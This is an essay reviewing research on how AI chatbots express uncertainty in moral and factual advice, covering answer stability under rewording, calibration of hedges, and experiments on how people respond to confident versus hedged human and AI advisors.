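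The improvement may have come from dropout weakening some models' bias towards a particular label or position. Oh and Demberg (2025) report in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can alter models' moral answers. When Kwon and colleagues relabelled the options "A" and "B", most of the improvement remained, so a bias towards the number 1 can't explain all of it. However, a bias towards whichever option comes first could persist after relabelling.

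Kwon and colleagues also ran a small blind check with three annotators and 100 of Qwen3-1.7B's answers. With dropout, the mean squared error against the annotators' average choices fell from 0.369 to 0.263. If both sets of choices ran from 0 to 1, as they seem to, a model that always answered 50% would have scored 0.25 or lower, which is better than the result with dropout. They add that dropout can worsen the match on some considerations, such as age and species, and that models should ideally learn uncertainty from their training data.

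### Whether the advice survives rewording

Another substitute, which doesn't require a panel, is to check whether a chatbot's answers are consistent. If it answers yes to both "Should I keep my promise?" and "Should I break my promise and take the better offer?", high confidence in both answers can't be justified.

Inconsistency of this kind is common. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. Most of the models were biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse with the wording of the question. The 474 people showed no such bias. The result held in a further study with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

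The bias probably comes from training. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had the bias, while the version without fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's responses aren't enough to detect such biases. That makes sense, since a rater who sees only one wording can't notice that another would have produced the opposite advice.

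An unstable verdict is some evidence that a case is hard. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about the rate expected from asking again. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. The flips were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, and models flipped more often on dilemmas where their verdicts varied between repeated runs (correlations of 0.37 to 0.71).

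Only repeating the same question would have been a poor test, however. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always gave the same verdict again, which makes them look almost certain. Changing how the researchers asked for a verdict had a larger effect. A model reached the same verdict only 35.7% of the time across all three versions, which asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, or gave the dilemma with no instructions.

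But an unstable answer doesn't always indicate moral doubt. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials with ten recent models on 20 dilemmas. Some trials tested whether the model approved of an action, and others whether it opposed it. On a scale where −1 means always answering "no" to both questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with its extended reasoning turned off. This score came from two biases unrelated to ethics. About three quarters of it was a bias towards the word "no", and the rest was a bias towards whichever option came last.

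A model can also pass the simple test and still be biased. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, scored only −0.08 on the same scale. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed.

Huang also had the models rate how acceptable each action was on numerical scales, and these ratings were much steadier. They typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent wordings, on a scale from −1 to 1. The decisions that models stated in their own words agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). So a model can have a fairly stable leaning that yes-or-no questions obscure. This is mildly reassuring for people who get advice in full sentences, although many of them will have asked a yes-or-no question.

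Stability is a limited standard for judging advice, even when researchers measure it well. A chatbot that always recommends following the rule, or always recommends doing nothing, is perfectly stable. Cheung and colleagues found that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and a firm habit of that sort could make advice consistently bad. Some changes in the question should also change the answer. For example, a good advisor would reconsider if the seller added that the uncle had already bought another laptop. A change of viewpoint is harder to classify, because the same story may suggest different things about what happened when an onlooker tells it instead of the seller.

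### Clear cases

Some moral questions are easy. Almost everyone agrees that you shouldn't torture a dog for fun, and that you should pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond even if it ruins your shoes. For questions like these, researchers can fill in the outcome o with little controversy and compute an ordinary Brier score.

This penalizes chatbots that hedge about everything. One that is 60% confident that you should save the child scores 0.16, which is worse than the 0.0001 scored by one that is 99% confident. Models may already do reasonably well on clear cases. Sauter and Schirmer cite earlier work in which models' choices matched people's preferences when there was little ambiguity, although matching choices don't guarantee suitable confidence.

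Clear cases only call for high confidence, so a chatbot that is 99% sure of everything would do very well on them and might still do badly on the laptop case. They also can't show whether a chatbot is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure, because nobody should be only 70% sure that torturing dogs is wrong. People's sense of which cases are clear also changes over time.

A developer could combine clear cases with rewording by requiring the AI to express high confidence about the dog and the pond, and lower confidence wherever harmless changes to the question flip its advice. This could justify a rough distinction between "I'm sure", "I lean towards" and "I'm torn", but not an exact figure for the laptop. For most moral advice, a percentage would suggest more precision than any of these tests can support.

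### Whether the words match the confidence

Even if a model's confidence were sensible, its words would still have to convey it. Researchers have studied this mainly with factual questions. They often estimate a model's internal confidence by asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers contradict each other. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that models often sounded almost completely decisive even when they were very uncertain by this measure. Telling them to express uncertainty helped somewhat, but the wording of the instruction made no consistent difference.

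Tao and colleagues tested models on short factual questions and compared their hedges with how often their answers were right. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 had an expected calibration error of 0.54. When the researchers told it to hedge if unsure, the error fell to 0.20. GPT-5's error was 0.47 with or without the instruction. The default wording of at least some models therefore conveys less about their reliability than it could.

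A model might also use hedges consistently but in its own way, such as saying "perhaps" when it is nearly sure, and users could learn to interpret them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They calculated a model's average internal confidence when it used each hedge, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence on other questions. The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 within the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one. Moral advice differs from factual questions more than most factual datasets differ from each other, so users who learn what a model's "perhaps" means from trivia may still misread it in moral advice.

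Models' confidence was also similar across different hedges. Their ranking of hedges by confidence seemed fairly consistent across datasets partly because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as a hedge of its own. Excluding that category lowered Qwen3-32B's average rank correlation between datasets from 0.88 to 0.27. A user could therefore learn something from whether this model hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses.

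People interpret hedges in their own ways. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's numerical readings of 115 expressions and compared some of them with values for GPT-4o. People put "very likely" at 0.853 on average, while the value for GPT-4o was 0.355. The researchers chose the GPT-4o values that best predicted whether its answers to science questions were right, so 0.355 reflects its record when using the phrase and doesn't mean that it uses "very likely" to mean "improbable". The method gave plain "likely" a value of 0, probably mostly because there were too few examples.

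Averaging people's readings of a hedge also hides a lot of variation. Tao and colleagues point out that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" as 30% confidence and another as 70%. In moral advice, "I believe you should keep your promise" can also sound like a statement of principle, and a reader who hears it that way may think the advisor is more sure rather than less.

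## How people judge human advisors who are unsure

### Confidence as a sign of competence

Psychologists have often studied reactions to unsure advisors by using fictional human advisors who make factual predictions, such as whether a share price will rise. Many explain the results with the confidence heuristic, the tendency to treat an advisor's confidence as a sign of competence.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, used the confidence heuristic to explain the results of three experiments. In each one, students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. The students tended to prefer an overconfident advisor to one who was reasonably well calibrated. An early account, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), adds that there were 24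 stocks and that both advisors predicted the same number correctly. Two thirds of the students would still rather have hired the overconfident advisor. They thought this advisor knew more, and in the third experiment confidence also affected how many correct predictions they thought an advisor had made. Because the two advisors were right equally often, the overconfident one's excess confidence led to a worse Brier score, a measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts.

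Someone who knows nothing else about two advisors may do well to follow this heuristic and pick the more confident one. In earlier experiments, where advisors expressed the confidence they really had, confidence often went along with accuracy. But advisors can exaggerate. In the experiments of *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, overconfidence helped advisors sell their advice, and competition between advisors made them more overconfident.

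Some people distrust high confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants who did badly took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's third experiment, which suggested that people who enjoy thinking prefer the overconfident advisor more than others do. But enjoying thinking and checking one's first answer are different traits, so both findings could be right.

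Palmeira and Heath also found that advisors seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if this lowered their average confidence. Such an advisor at least appears to distinguish easy questions from hard ones. If the same holds for moral advice, a friend who is certain about the drowning child and torn about the laptop should seem wiser than one who is torn about both.

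### When errors come to light

Confidence can backfire once people learn that the advisor was wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with invented court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the cases in more detail. In the first experiment, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being unsure, and in half of the versions the witness got the time of the thief's departure wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the confident witness more credible than the unsure one when neither made the error, but less credible when both did.

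That is only about 12 students per version, but the second experiment had 103 participants and showed the same reversal. Two witnesses gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, and participants at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unsure one more credible. These errors were unrelated to the accident, so participants seem to have drawn a general conclusion about how far to trust each witness's confidence.

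MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney take a similar view in a later paper. They think people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match, and then judge the source by that match.

Such evidence isn't always available. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied how easily people could get it. In their first study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from a fictional advisor. The confident advisors stated 95% confidence on average and the unsure ones 30%. Some advisors were right about all of the first five photographs, and others were wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight after each photograph.

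Participants then rated their advisor's credibility. Among the accurate advisors, the confident ones scored 4.00 and the unsure ones 3.67. Among the inaccurate advisors, the confident ones scored 2.23 and the unsure ones 2.84. Sounding confident therefore gained an accurate advisor 0.33 points and cost an inaccurate one 0.61. An advisor who cared only about ratings, and who had probability p of being right, would do better to sound confident if

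0.33p > 0.61(1 − p)

which means if p is above about 65%. This is only a rough illustration, because these advisors were always right or always wrong, but it resembles the threshold that Kalai and colleagues want to build into the grading of language models. When people can see the errors, they give advisors some reason to hedge.

In the second study, 377 people did a similar task. Some got free feedback on whether their advisor had been right, some could get it by giving up a ticket in a cash-prize lottery, and some got none. Sah and colleagues measured persuasion by how far people moved towards the advice. If someone first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 from the advisor and settles on 165, they have moved 15 of the 20 pounds, which gives a score of 0.75.

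| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Persuasion by confident advisors | Persuasion by unsure advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Without feedback, participants followed wrong advice about as much as right advice, so when advisors were wrong, the confident ones misled them more.

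Where feedback was for sale, 53% of people with an unsure advisor bought it at least once, compared with 35% of people with a confident advisor. The researchers had assigned the advisors at random, so the hedging itself probably led more people to check, which counts in its favour regardless of ratings. People who didn't check rated their advisors fairly low on credibility, but the confident advisors still persuaded them about twice as much as the unsure ones did (0.83 against 0.42). This last comparison is weaker evidence because people chose whether to check, but it suggests that ratings can understate an advisor's influence.

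Moral advice is mostly like the condition without feedback, because events can show that a prediction about the uncle was wrong but not that an advisor misjudged how much a promise matters. A confident moral advisor should therefore keep the advantage for a long time. This may not hold for people who already have a firm view. Someone convinced that promises are binding might immediately see advice to sell online as a mistake, and think worse of a friend who gave it very confidently.

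### Unsure advisors and uncertain advice

In a financial forecast, the advisor's confidence is hard to separate from the content of the advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated them in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports game. In nine studies they then made a forecast and rated the advice, and in the other two they chose between two advisors.

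Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes experiments that varied an advisor's confidence by including or omitting "I am not sure, but I think" before a prediction that the Chicago Cubs would win. The researchers varied the certainty of the advice by replacing the flat prediction with a 57% chance of a win, a statement that the Cubs were "more likely" to win or, for questions about scores, a range such as 197 to 217 points. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed.

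As in earlier research, participants gave lower ratings to advisors who said they were not sure than to confident ones. But they rated advice that gave a probability, gave a range or called an outcome "more likely" at least as highly as predictions made without qualification. When they had to choose between two advisors, they were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice.

An advisor who gives the Cubs a 57% chance of winning expects to be wrong about 43 of every 100 such games. That is a much franker admission of doubt than "I'm not sure", but participants didn't seem to mind it as long as the advisor appeared to know how uncertain the outcome was.

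The one exception was that participants disliked it when an otherwise confident advisor added "probably". A lack of detail can't easily explain this, because "the Cubs will probably win" tells us about as much as "the Cubs are more likely to win". Perhaps "more likely" sounds like a description of the two teams, while "probably" sounds like the advisor is backing away from a prediction. The exception matters because "probably" is a common hedge.

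Most sports fans know that the better team often loses, so they can see that "will win" is too confident. Not everyone sees moral questions that way. A seller who has gone back and forth all evening may find a firm verdict about the laptop just as presumptuous, but one who believes that promises must be kept may find it bizarre to be told there is a 57% chance that they ought to keep theirs. It is also unclear how the finding applies to a reply like "I'm about 75% confident that you should sell the laptop to your uncle". The figure in the Cubs example is the chance of an outcome in the game, but this one is the speaker's level of confidence, so the reply combines the precision that people accepted with the first-person doubt that they disliked.

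In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons tested whether people follow uncertain advice in 12 further studies with 17,615 participants. Ten studies were about sports, one was about deaths from COVID-19 and one was about other people's preferences. Participants first made their own prediction and then saw an advisor's best guess, such as a total of 45 points in a football game. In each study, at least half of them also saw an interval around the guess, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose which prediction to submit for a cash bonus.

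In the sports studies, the interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advisor's prediction over their own. The effect went in this direction in nine of those ten studies and was statistically significant in five. It's small, but it contradicts the idea that advisors must hide doubt to get people to take their advice.

An expression of doubt that seems honest can also make bad advice more credible. The persuasive effect of giving an interval didn't depend on the quality of the advice. In one study, the researchers spoiled some participants' advice by adding or subtracting a random number of baseball hits. Those participants' own predictions were better than the advice, so an interval that persuaded them to abandon their predictions would have made them less accurate.

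Moral advice has no obvious equivalent of an interval. An advisor could give a range for how much extra money would make it fair for the seller to break the promise, such as "somewhere between $300 and $1,000". The seller would at least learn that the extra $100 is well below that range.

### Doubt about oneself and doubt about the world

People may dislike hearing "I'm not sure" less because it expresses doubt than because it makes the doubt seem like the advisor's fault. In *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, Løhre and Teigen had 259 people read about leaders choosing between two options, such as two innovation projects. Each leader said either "I am quite uncertain" or "It is quite uncertain" which option had more promise, and then picked one. Participants rated the leaders who used the impersonal wording as much more competent, a large difference of 0.97 standard deviations.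 When leaders expressed certainty, the choice between "I am" and "It is" made hardly any difference.

In a second experiment with 221 people, some leaders delayed their choice so they could gather more information. Participants rated these leaders as more competent than those who chose immediately, and expressing personal doubt did not particularly hurt their ratings. Among leaders who chose immediately, the advantage of impersonal wording was smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations, and not statistically significant. The large effect in the first experiment may therefore be an overestimate.

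Participants also expected more information to reduce a leader's personal uncertainty, but not uncertainty about the situation. That would explain why "I'm uncertain" sounds worse from someone who then chooses anyway, since they could have found out more first. By the same reasoning, a friend who says "I'm not sure, so tell me what your uncle is like" might not be judged worse for admitting doubt, because they are asking for information that could reduce it.

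Løhre reports in *When leaders disclose uncertainty* that people, when asked directly, generally say they want leaders to be open about uncertainty. But their ratings of leaders who do this are less favorable than this preference would suggest. Decision-makers seem to be aware of this, because they were more willing to reveal doubt when they could attribute it to the situation.

This gives advisors a reason to present their own ignorance as a hard question, and people may not notice. In *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, Woo (2025) ran five experiments on whether people prefer advice whose wording fits the kind of uncertainty they face. Participants paid little attention to the fit. So if a friend who has never thought about promises says "it's unclear what's right", the seller may well think better of the friend for it.

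### Hesitation and moral character

Hesitating over a moral question can also affect what people think of someone's character. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) asked 119 people to judge two men who had each found a wallet full of cash. Justin decided quickly what to do, and Nate decided after long deliberation. In one version both men handed the wallet in, and in the other both kept the money.

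Participants thought better of Justin, who decided quickly, than of Nate, who decided slowly, when both handed the wallet in, and worse of him when both kept the cash. They took speed as a sign of certainty, rating Justin's certainty at 6.17 out of 7 and Nate's at 2.33, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in the two men's moral ratings. Critcher and colleagues compare the decision to a tug-of-war between good and bad motives. If it takes a long time, the two sides must be fairly evenly matched, so a man who deliberates before returning a wallet must have been seriously tempted to keep it.

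Their second experiment tested this explanation with 553 students and a more disturbing story. Pamela is struggling to support two children. Her rich employer, whose interest in her son already makes her suspicious, offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. She accepts or refuses after three seconds or three days. Students judged her more harshly when she accepted quickly than when she accepted slowly. When she refused quickly, they thought her motive to protect her children was stronger, but they rated her character only slightly higher, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The evidence that hesitation counts against people who end up doing the right thing therefore comes mainly from the wallet story.

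In both stories, the right answer is obvious and the wrong one would bring the person money, so hesitation looks like temptation. In the laptop case, though, it might look like taking both the promise and the money seriously. The people in these stories were also deciding for themselves, whereas a friend advising the seller has no stake in the extra $100. An advisor's doubt should therefore be a weaker sign of greed, although "I'm not sure you should hand the wallet in" could still suggest a shaky grasp of right and wrong.

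Sacrificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem are different because either choice has a serious moral downside. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, people judged someone who refused the sacrifice to be 0.74 standard deviations more moral than someone who endorsed it. They also thought somewhat better of someone who chose to help a relative than of someone who chose to help a greater number of strangers (0.29 standard deviations). *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* examines how much such impressions depend on factors such as how many lives the sacrifice would save, whether the harm is deadly and whether the decision-maker caused the situation.

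Neither comparison shows how people judge someone who finds the choice difficult, but the tug-of-war account makes a prediction. If a long struggle makes people's judgments less extreme, a person who endorses the sacrifice should look better for having agonised over it, since the agony shows concern for the victim, and a person who refuses should look slightly worse. On this account, whether hesitation helps or hurts an advisor's reputation depends on which answer the listener already thinks is right.

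None of these experiments had human advisors give the same moral recommendation with and without a hedge. Such a test would need to measure perceived competence and character separately, because a hedge could affect them differently. A friend who says "I'm not sure, but I think you should keep your promise" might seem less expert than one who just says to keep it, but also kinder or more honest.

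### What could carry over to an AI

The finding about intervals is the easiest to extend to AI, because in 10 of the 12 studies the advisor was a statistical model. Evidently, a stated margin of error can persuade people even when they don't imagine a human mind behind the forecast. But a model that predicts football scores is very different from a chatbot that recommends keeping a promise, and the participants were making forecasts for money.

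People could also react to a chatbot's exposed errors as they do to a human advisor's, since they only need to compare what the advisor claimed with what turned out to be true. The accident witnesses lost credibility over a side issue. If a chatbot confidently gets a date wrong, people might likewise trust its advice about promises somewhat less, and perhaps they should.

The confidence heuristic relies only on the assumption that more confident advisors tend to know more. People may well assume the same of a fluent machine, and experiments with factual AI answers can test whether they do. The assumption would be riskier with a machine than with a friend, because the default wording of some models is a poor guide to how often they are right.

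When a leader says "I'm not sure," it suggests that they should have found out more. It is less clear how people react when a chatbot says it. Users might judge the chatbot the same way, or they might ignore the phrase as a stock disclaimer. Their reaction probably depends on whether they think a chatbot can be unsure.

Judgments of character depend most heavily on beliefs about the mind of whoever is being judged. Nobody with an ordinary view of chatbots would think one was tempted by the cash in the wallet, and its response time is little evidence of a struggle between motives. Users who believe a chatbot has motives might judge its hesitation much as they would a person's. Others could still object to a chatbot that sounded unsure whether to torture a dog, but would be more likely to blame the company that built it.

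## What hedged wording does to reliance on factual AI answers

Factual questions have known correct answers, so researchers can measure how much people like a hedged AI answer, how often they follow it and how often they end up right. With moral advice, researchers can rarely measure whether people end up right.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. The experiment ran in September 2023, with answers from that summer's version of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, but people's reactions to hedges may have changed less.

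Participants could use any source they liked, and one group had no AI. The others also got answers from a fictional search engine, "AI system A", which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Some saw only unhedged answers. Others saw hedges on half of the answers, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedging did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences from the group that saw no hedges.

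| Outcome | No hedges (104 people) | First-person hedges (92) | Impersonal hedges (94) | No AI (114) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer is right | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |

First-person hedges helped users the most. They made people agree with the AI less, trust its answers less and get more questions right. They also made people less keen to use the system, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal in its answers".

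Kim and colleagues found only limited evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Impersonal hedges changed agreement, confidence and accuracy in the same direction as first-person hedges, but by about half as much, and none of those changes was significant. However, when the study compared the two kinds directly, the only significant difference was in people's wish to use the system.

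That difference resembles the one Løhre and Teigen found for human leaders, who seemed less competent when they said "I am" uncertain than when they said "It is" uncertain. Among people who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. Over half thought the system had been unable to answer the particular question, and few dismissed the hedges as a stock disclaimer. Only a handful mentioned reasons such as avoiding liability or trying to seem human.

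Hedges placed at random improved accuracy because this AI was a poor advisor. It was right half the time, while people without it were right 74% of the time, so people could do better by relying on it less. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges were right only 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without the AI.

The first-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of all the AI's answers, even those without hedges. People in that group were right on 75.7% of questions where the AI hedged and 73.6% of those where it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are well above the 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge.

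### Lower trust and better discrimination

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, half of them wrongly, and a user accepts 80% of both the right and the wrong answers. After the developer adds hedges, the user might accept 60% of each (30 right answers and 30 wrong ones). Or the user might still accept 80% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones (40 right and 20 wrong). Overall acceptance falls from 80% to 60% in both cases, but the user simply trusts the AI less in the first case and has become better at discrimination (telling right answers from wrong ones) in the second.

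Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. When the AI was wrong, an impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. When the AI was right, the same kind of hedge lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1%. Both changes mostly reflect a loss of trust in the AI, as we would expect from hedges placed at random. The trade-off was somewhat better with first-person hedges, which raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when it was right. One possible reason is that they led people to check the answers. People in that group reported doing their own internet search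 for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, and a search is more likely to support a right answer than a wrong one.

People who only read an answer can't benefit in this way. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and most participants saw a signal of high or low confidence with it. Some signals were labels or percentages (85% or 30%), and others were remarks, such as a warning that "not many sources" list the same instructions.

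On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 when they came with a high-confidence signal and 3.62 when they came with a low one. Participants also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62. The signal was unrelated to whether an answer was right, but it affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Its effect didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so it changed how much participants trusted the answers without helping them tell right from wrong.

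Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, trust in the chatbot depended overwhelmingly on whether it had been right, and the differences between types of indicator disappeared. On average, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Similarly, confident witnesses lose credibility when jurors learn of an error. But people who saw a high-confidence signal generally started with more trust, so part of their larger fall may only have erased that difference.

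Part of the problem may be how people interpret confidence. In eight interviews Warren and colleagues ran before the experiment, some people took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, which would give that person a good reason not to check it again.

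### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

For hedges to help people tell right answers from wrong ones without checking, they have to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) tried to achieve this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by using the model's internal confidence. They asked people how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right, and compared these estimates with the model's confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers, especially when the explanations were long. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's confidence did, a difference the researchers call the discrimination gap.

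In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied how unsure the explanations sounded. They then applied a rule that selected, for each question, the explanation whose wording suited the model's confidence. Under this rule, people's confidence came closer to the model's for all three models, and the discrimination gap narrowed. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference. For the narrower gap, it was 6.48 in one experiment, which is moderate evidence, and over 100 in the other two, which is very strong evidence.

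This is good evidence that wording can convey what a model's confidence indicates about its errors. But the researchers applied their rule to responses they had already collected, which provides weaker evidence than testing a system that follows the rule from start to finish. The results also concern what people believed about the answers, and people can doubt an answer and still follow it. Adding uncertainty phrasing can help users gauge accuracy, as UC Irvine (2025) said when it announced the findings, but the benefit came from matching the phrasing to the model's confidence.

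Xu, Song and Lee (2025) compared low, medium and high levels of verbal uncertainty from an AI in a task based on the word-association game Codenames. Medium uncertainty did better than both low and high uncertainty on every measure, regardless of how accurate the AI was. Since users rated medium uncertainty above low, moderate hedging may not reduce their goodwill toward an AI.

However, the result doesn't show that medium uncertainty helps people judge when to trust an AI. If the same level works best for both accurate and inaccurate systems, using it everywhere won't help users tell them apart. A moderate hedge may also just sound reasonable in a word game, where several words could usually fit a clue. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty, but they also tell developers to put accuracy first, especially on difficult tasks or when the AI is not very capable.

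### Aiming hedges at errors

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle to test how much it would help if a developer could hedge only the wrong answers. A person sees a target pattern and describes the pieces needed, and an AI has to pick them from 24 similar-looking pieces. "The pink spiral piece" might fit two of them.

The researchers showed 210 people in the United Kingdom recorded turns from such puzzles. Participants took the role of the person giving instructions. For each turn, they judged whether the AI had picked the intended piece and how confident it sounded, then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

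Each participant saw one of five versions of the same turns. The first used the original messages, which were often vague and sometimes just repeated the instruction. The second added a precise description of the chosen piece. The third and fourth added hedges to these descriptions. In the third, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong turns and none of the right ones. In the fourth, they hedged according to the AI's own uncertainty. The fifth used the original messages but let participants see the board.

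| What participants saw | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Description of the piece | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong turns | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with the AI's own hedges | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
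| Original message and the board | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With only the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The descriptions helped a lot even though they didn't make the AI sound less confident, presumably because people could compare them with the instruction. This suggests that a checkable detail can partly substitute for a hedge. In moral advice, a chatbot could state its assumptions about the uncle, and the seller would know whether they were true.

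Adding accurate hedges to the description helped further. Acceptance of the wrong turns that the researchers hedged fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%, a statistically significant drop after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.014). Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which was not significant. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves grew by about 16 points. That increase was significant after correction for the tests on that outcome, but not after a stricter correction across all outcomes.

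For the other hedged version, the researchers asked the AI, GPT-4.1, how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when it spread the probability widely across the pieces. Of the 42 turns hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. But about 64% of all turns were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well.

For the errors these hedges caught, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%, which was not significant (p = 0.22). For the 13 correct turns they wrongly flagged, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, but the researchers didn't test that fall separately. Across all correct turns, acceptance fell by 18.4 points, which was also not significant (p = 0.09).

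By a rough calculation, these effects could cancel out. If someone judged all 42 hedged turns, a fall of 16 points on the 29 wrong ones would mean they accepted between four and five fewer errors. A fall of 38 points on the 13 right ones would mean they rejected about five more good moves. Whether this leaves them worse off depends on how serious each mistake is. Asking again about a good move wastes a little time, but accepting a wrong one may spoil the puzzle.

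Poelitz and colleagues conclude that the AI's own hedges can do more harm than good. People were significantly worse at separating right moves from wrong ones with these hedges than with accurately placed ones, a loss of 27 points. The evidence that the AI's hedges were worse than none is weaker, because the loss compared with the description alone was 11.5 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

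The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide partly because it was sometimes sure of the wrong piece. In a separate test, the researchers added more pieces that resembled the target. Errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the AI's stated uncertainty hardly changed. The AI often became confident in a single look-alike when it should have divided its confidence among several pieces. A system that hedges when it is unsure will miss these errors. It may also give users false reassurance, since they accepted 62% of the errors that the AI's own hedges missed, slightly more than the 56% they accepted with no hedges.

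The participants judged recorded turns and said what they would do, so the experiment doesn't show how many puzzles they would have completed. But it gives a sense of how much it matters where a hedge is placed, because the two hedged versions used the same wording and made the AI sound about equally unsure.

### Why hedging everything doesn't help people discriminate

If a chatbot puts "I'm not sure, but" in front of every answer, users learn at most that it makes mistakes, which they could have learned from a single warning on the first page. They may then accept fewer wrong answers, but unless they check, they have no reason to reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

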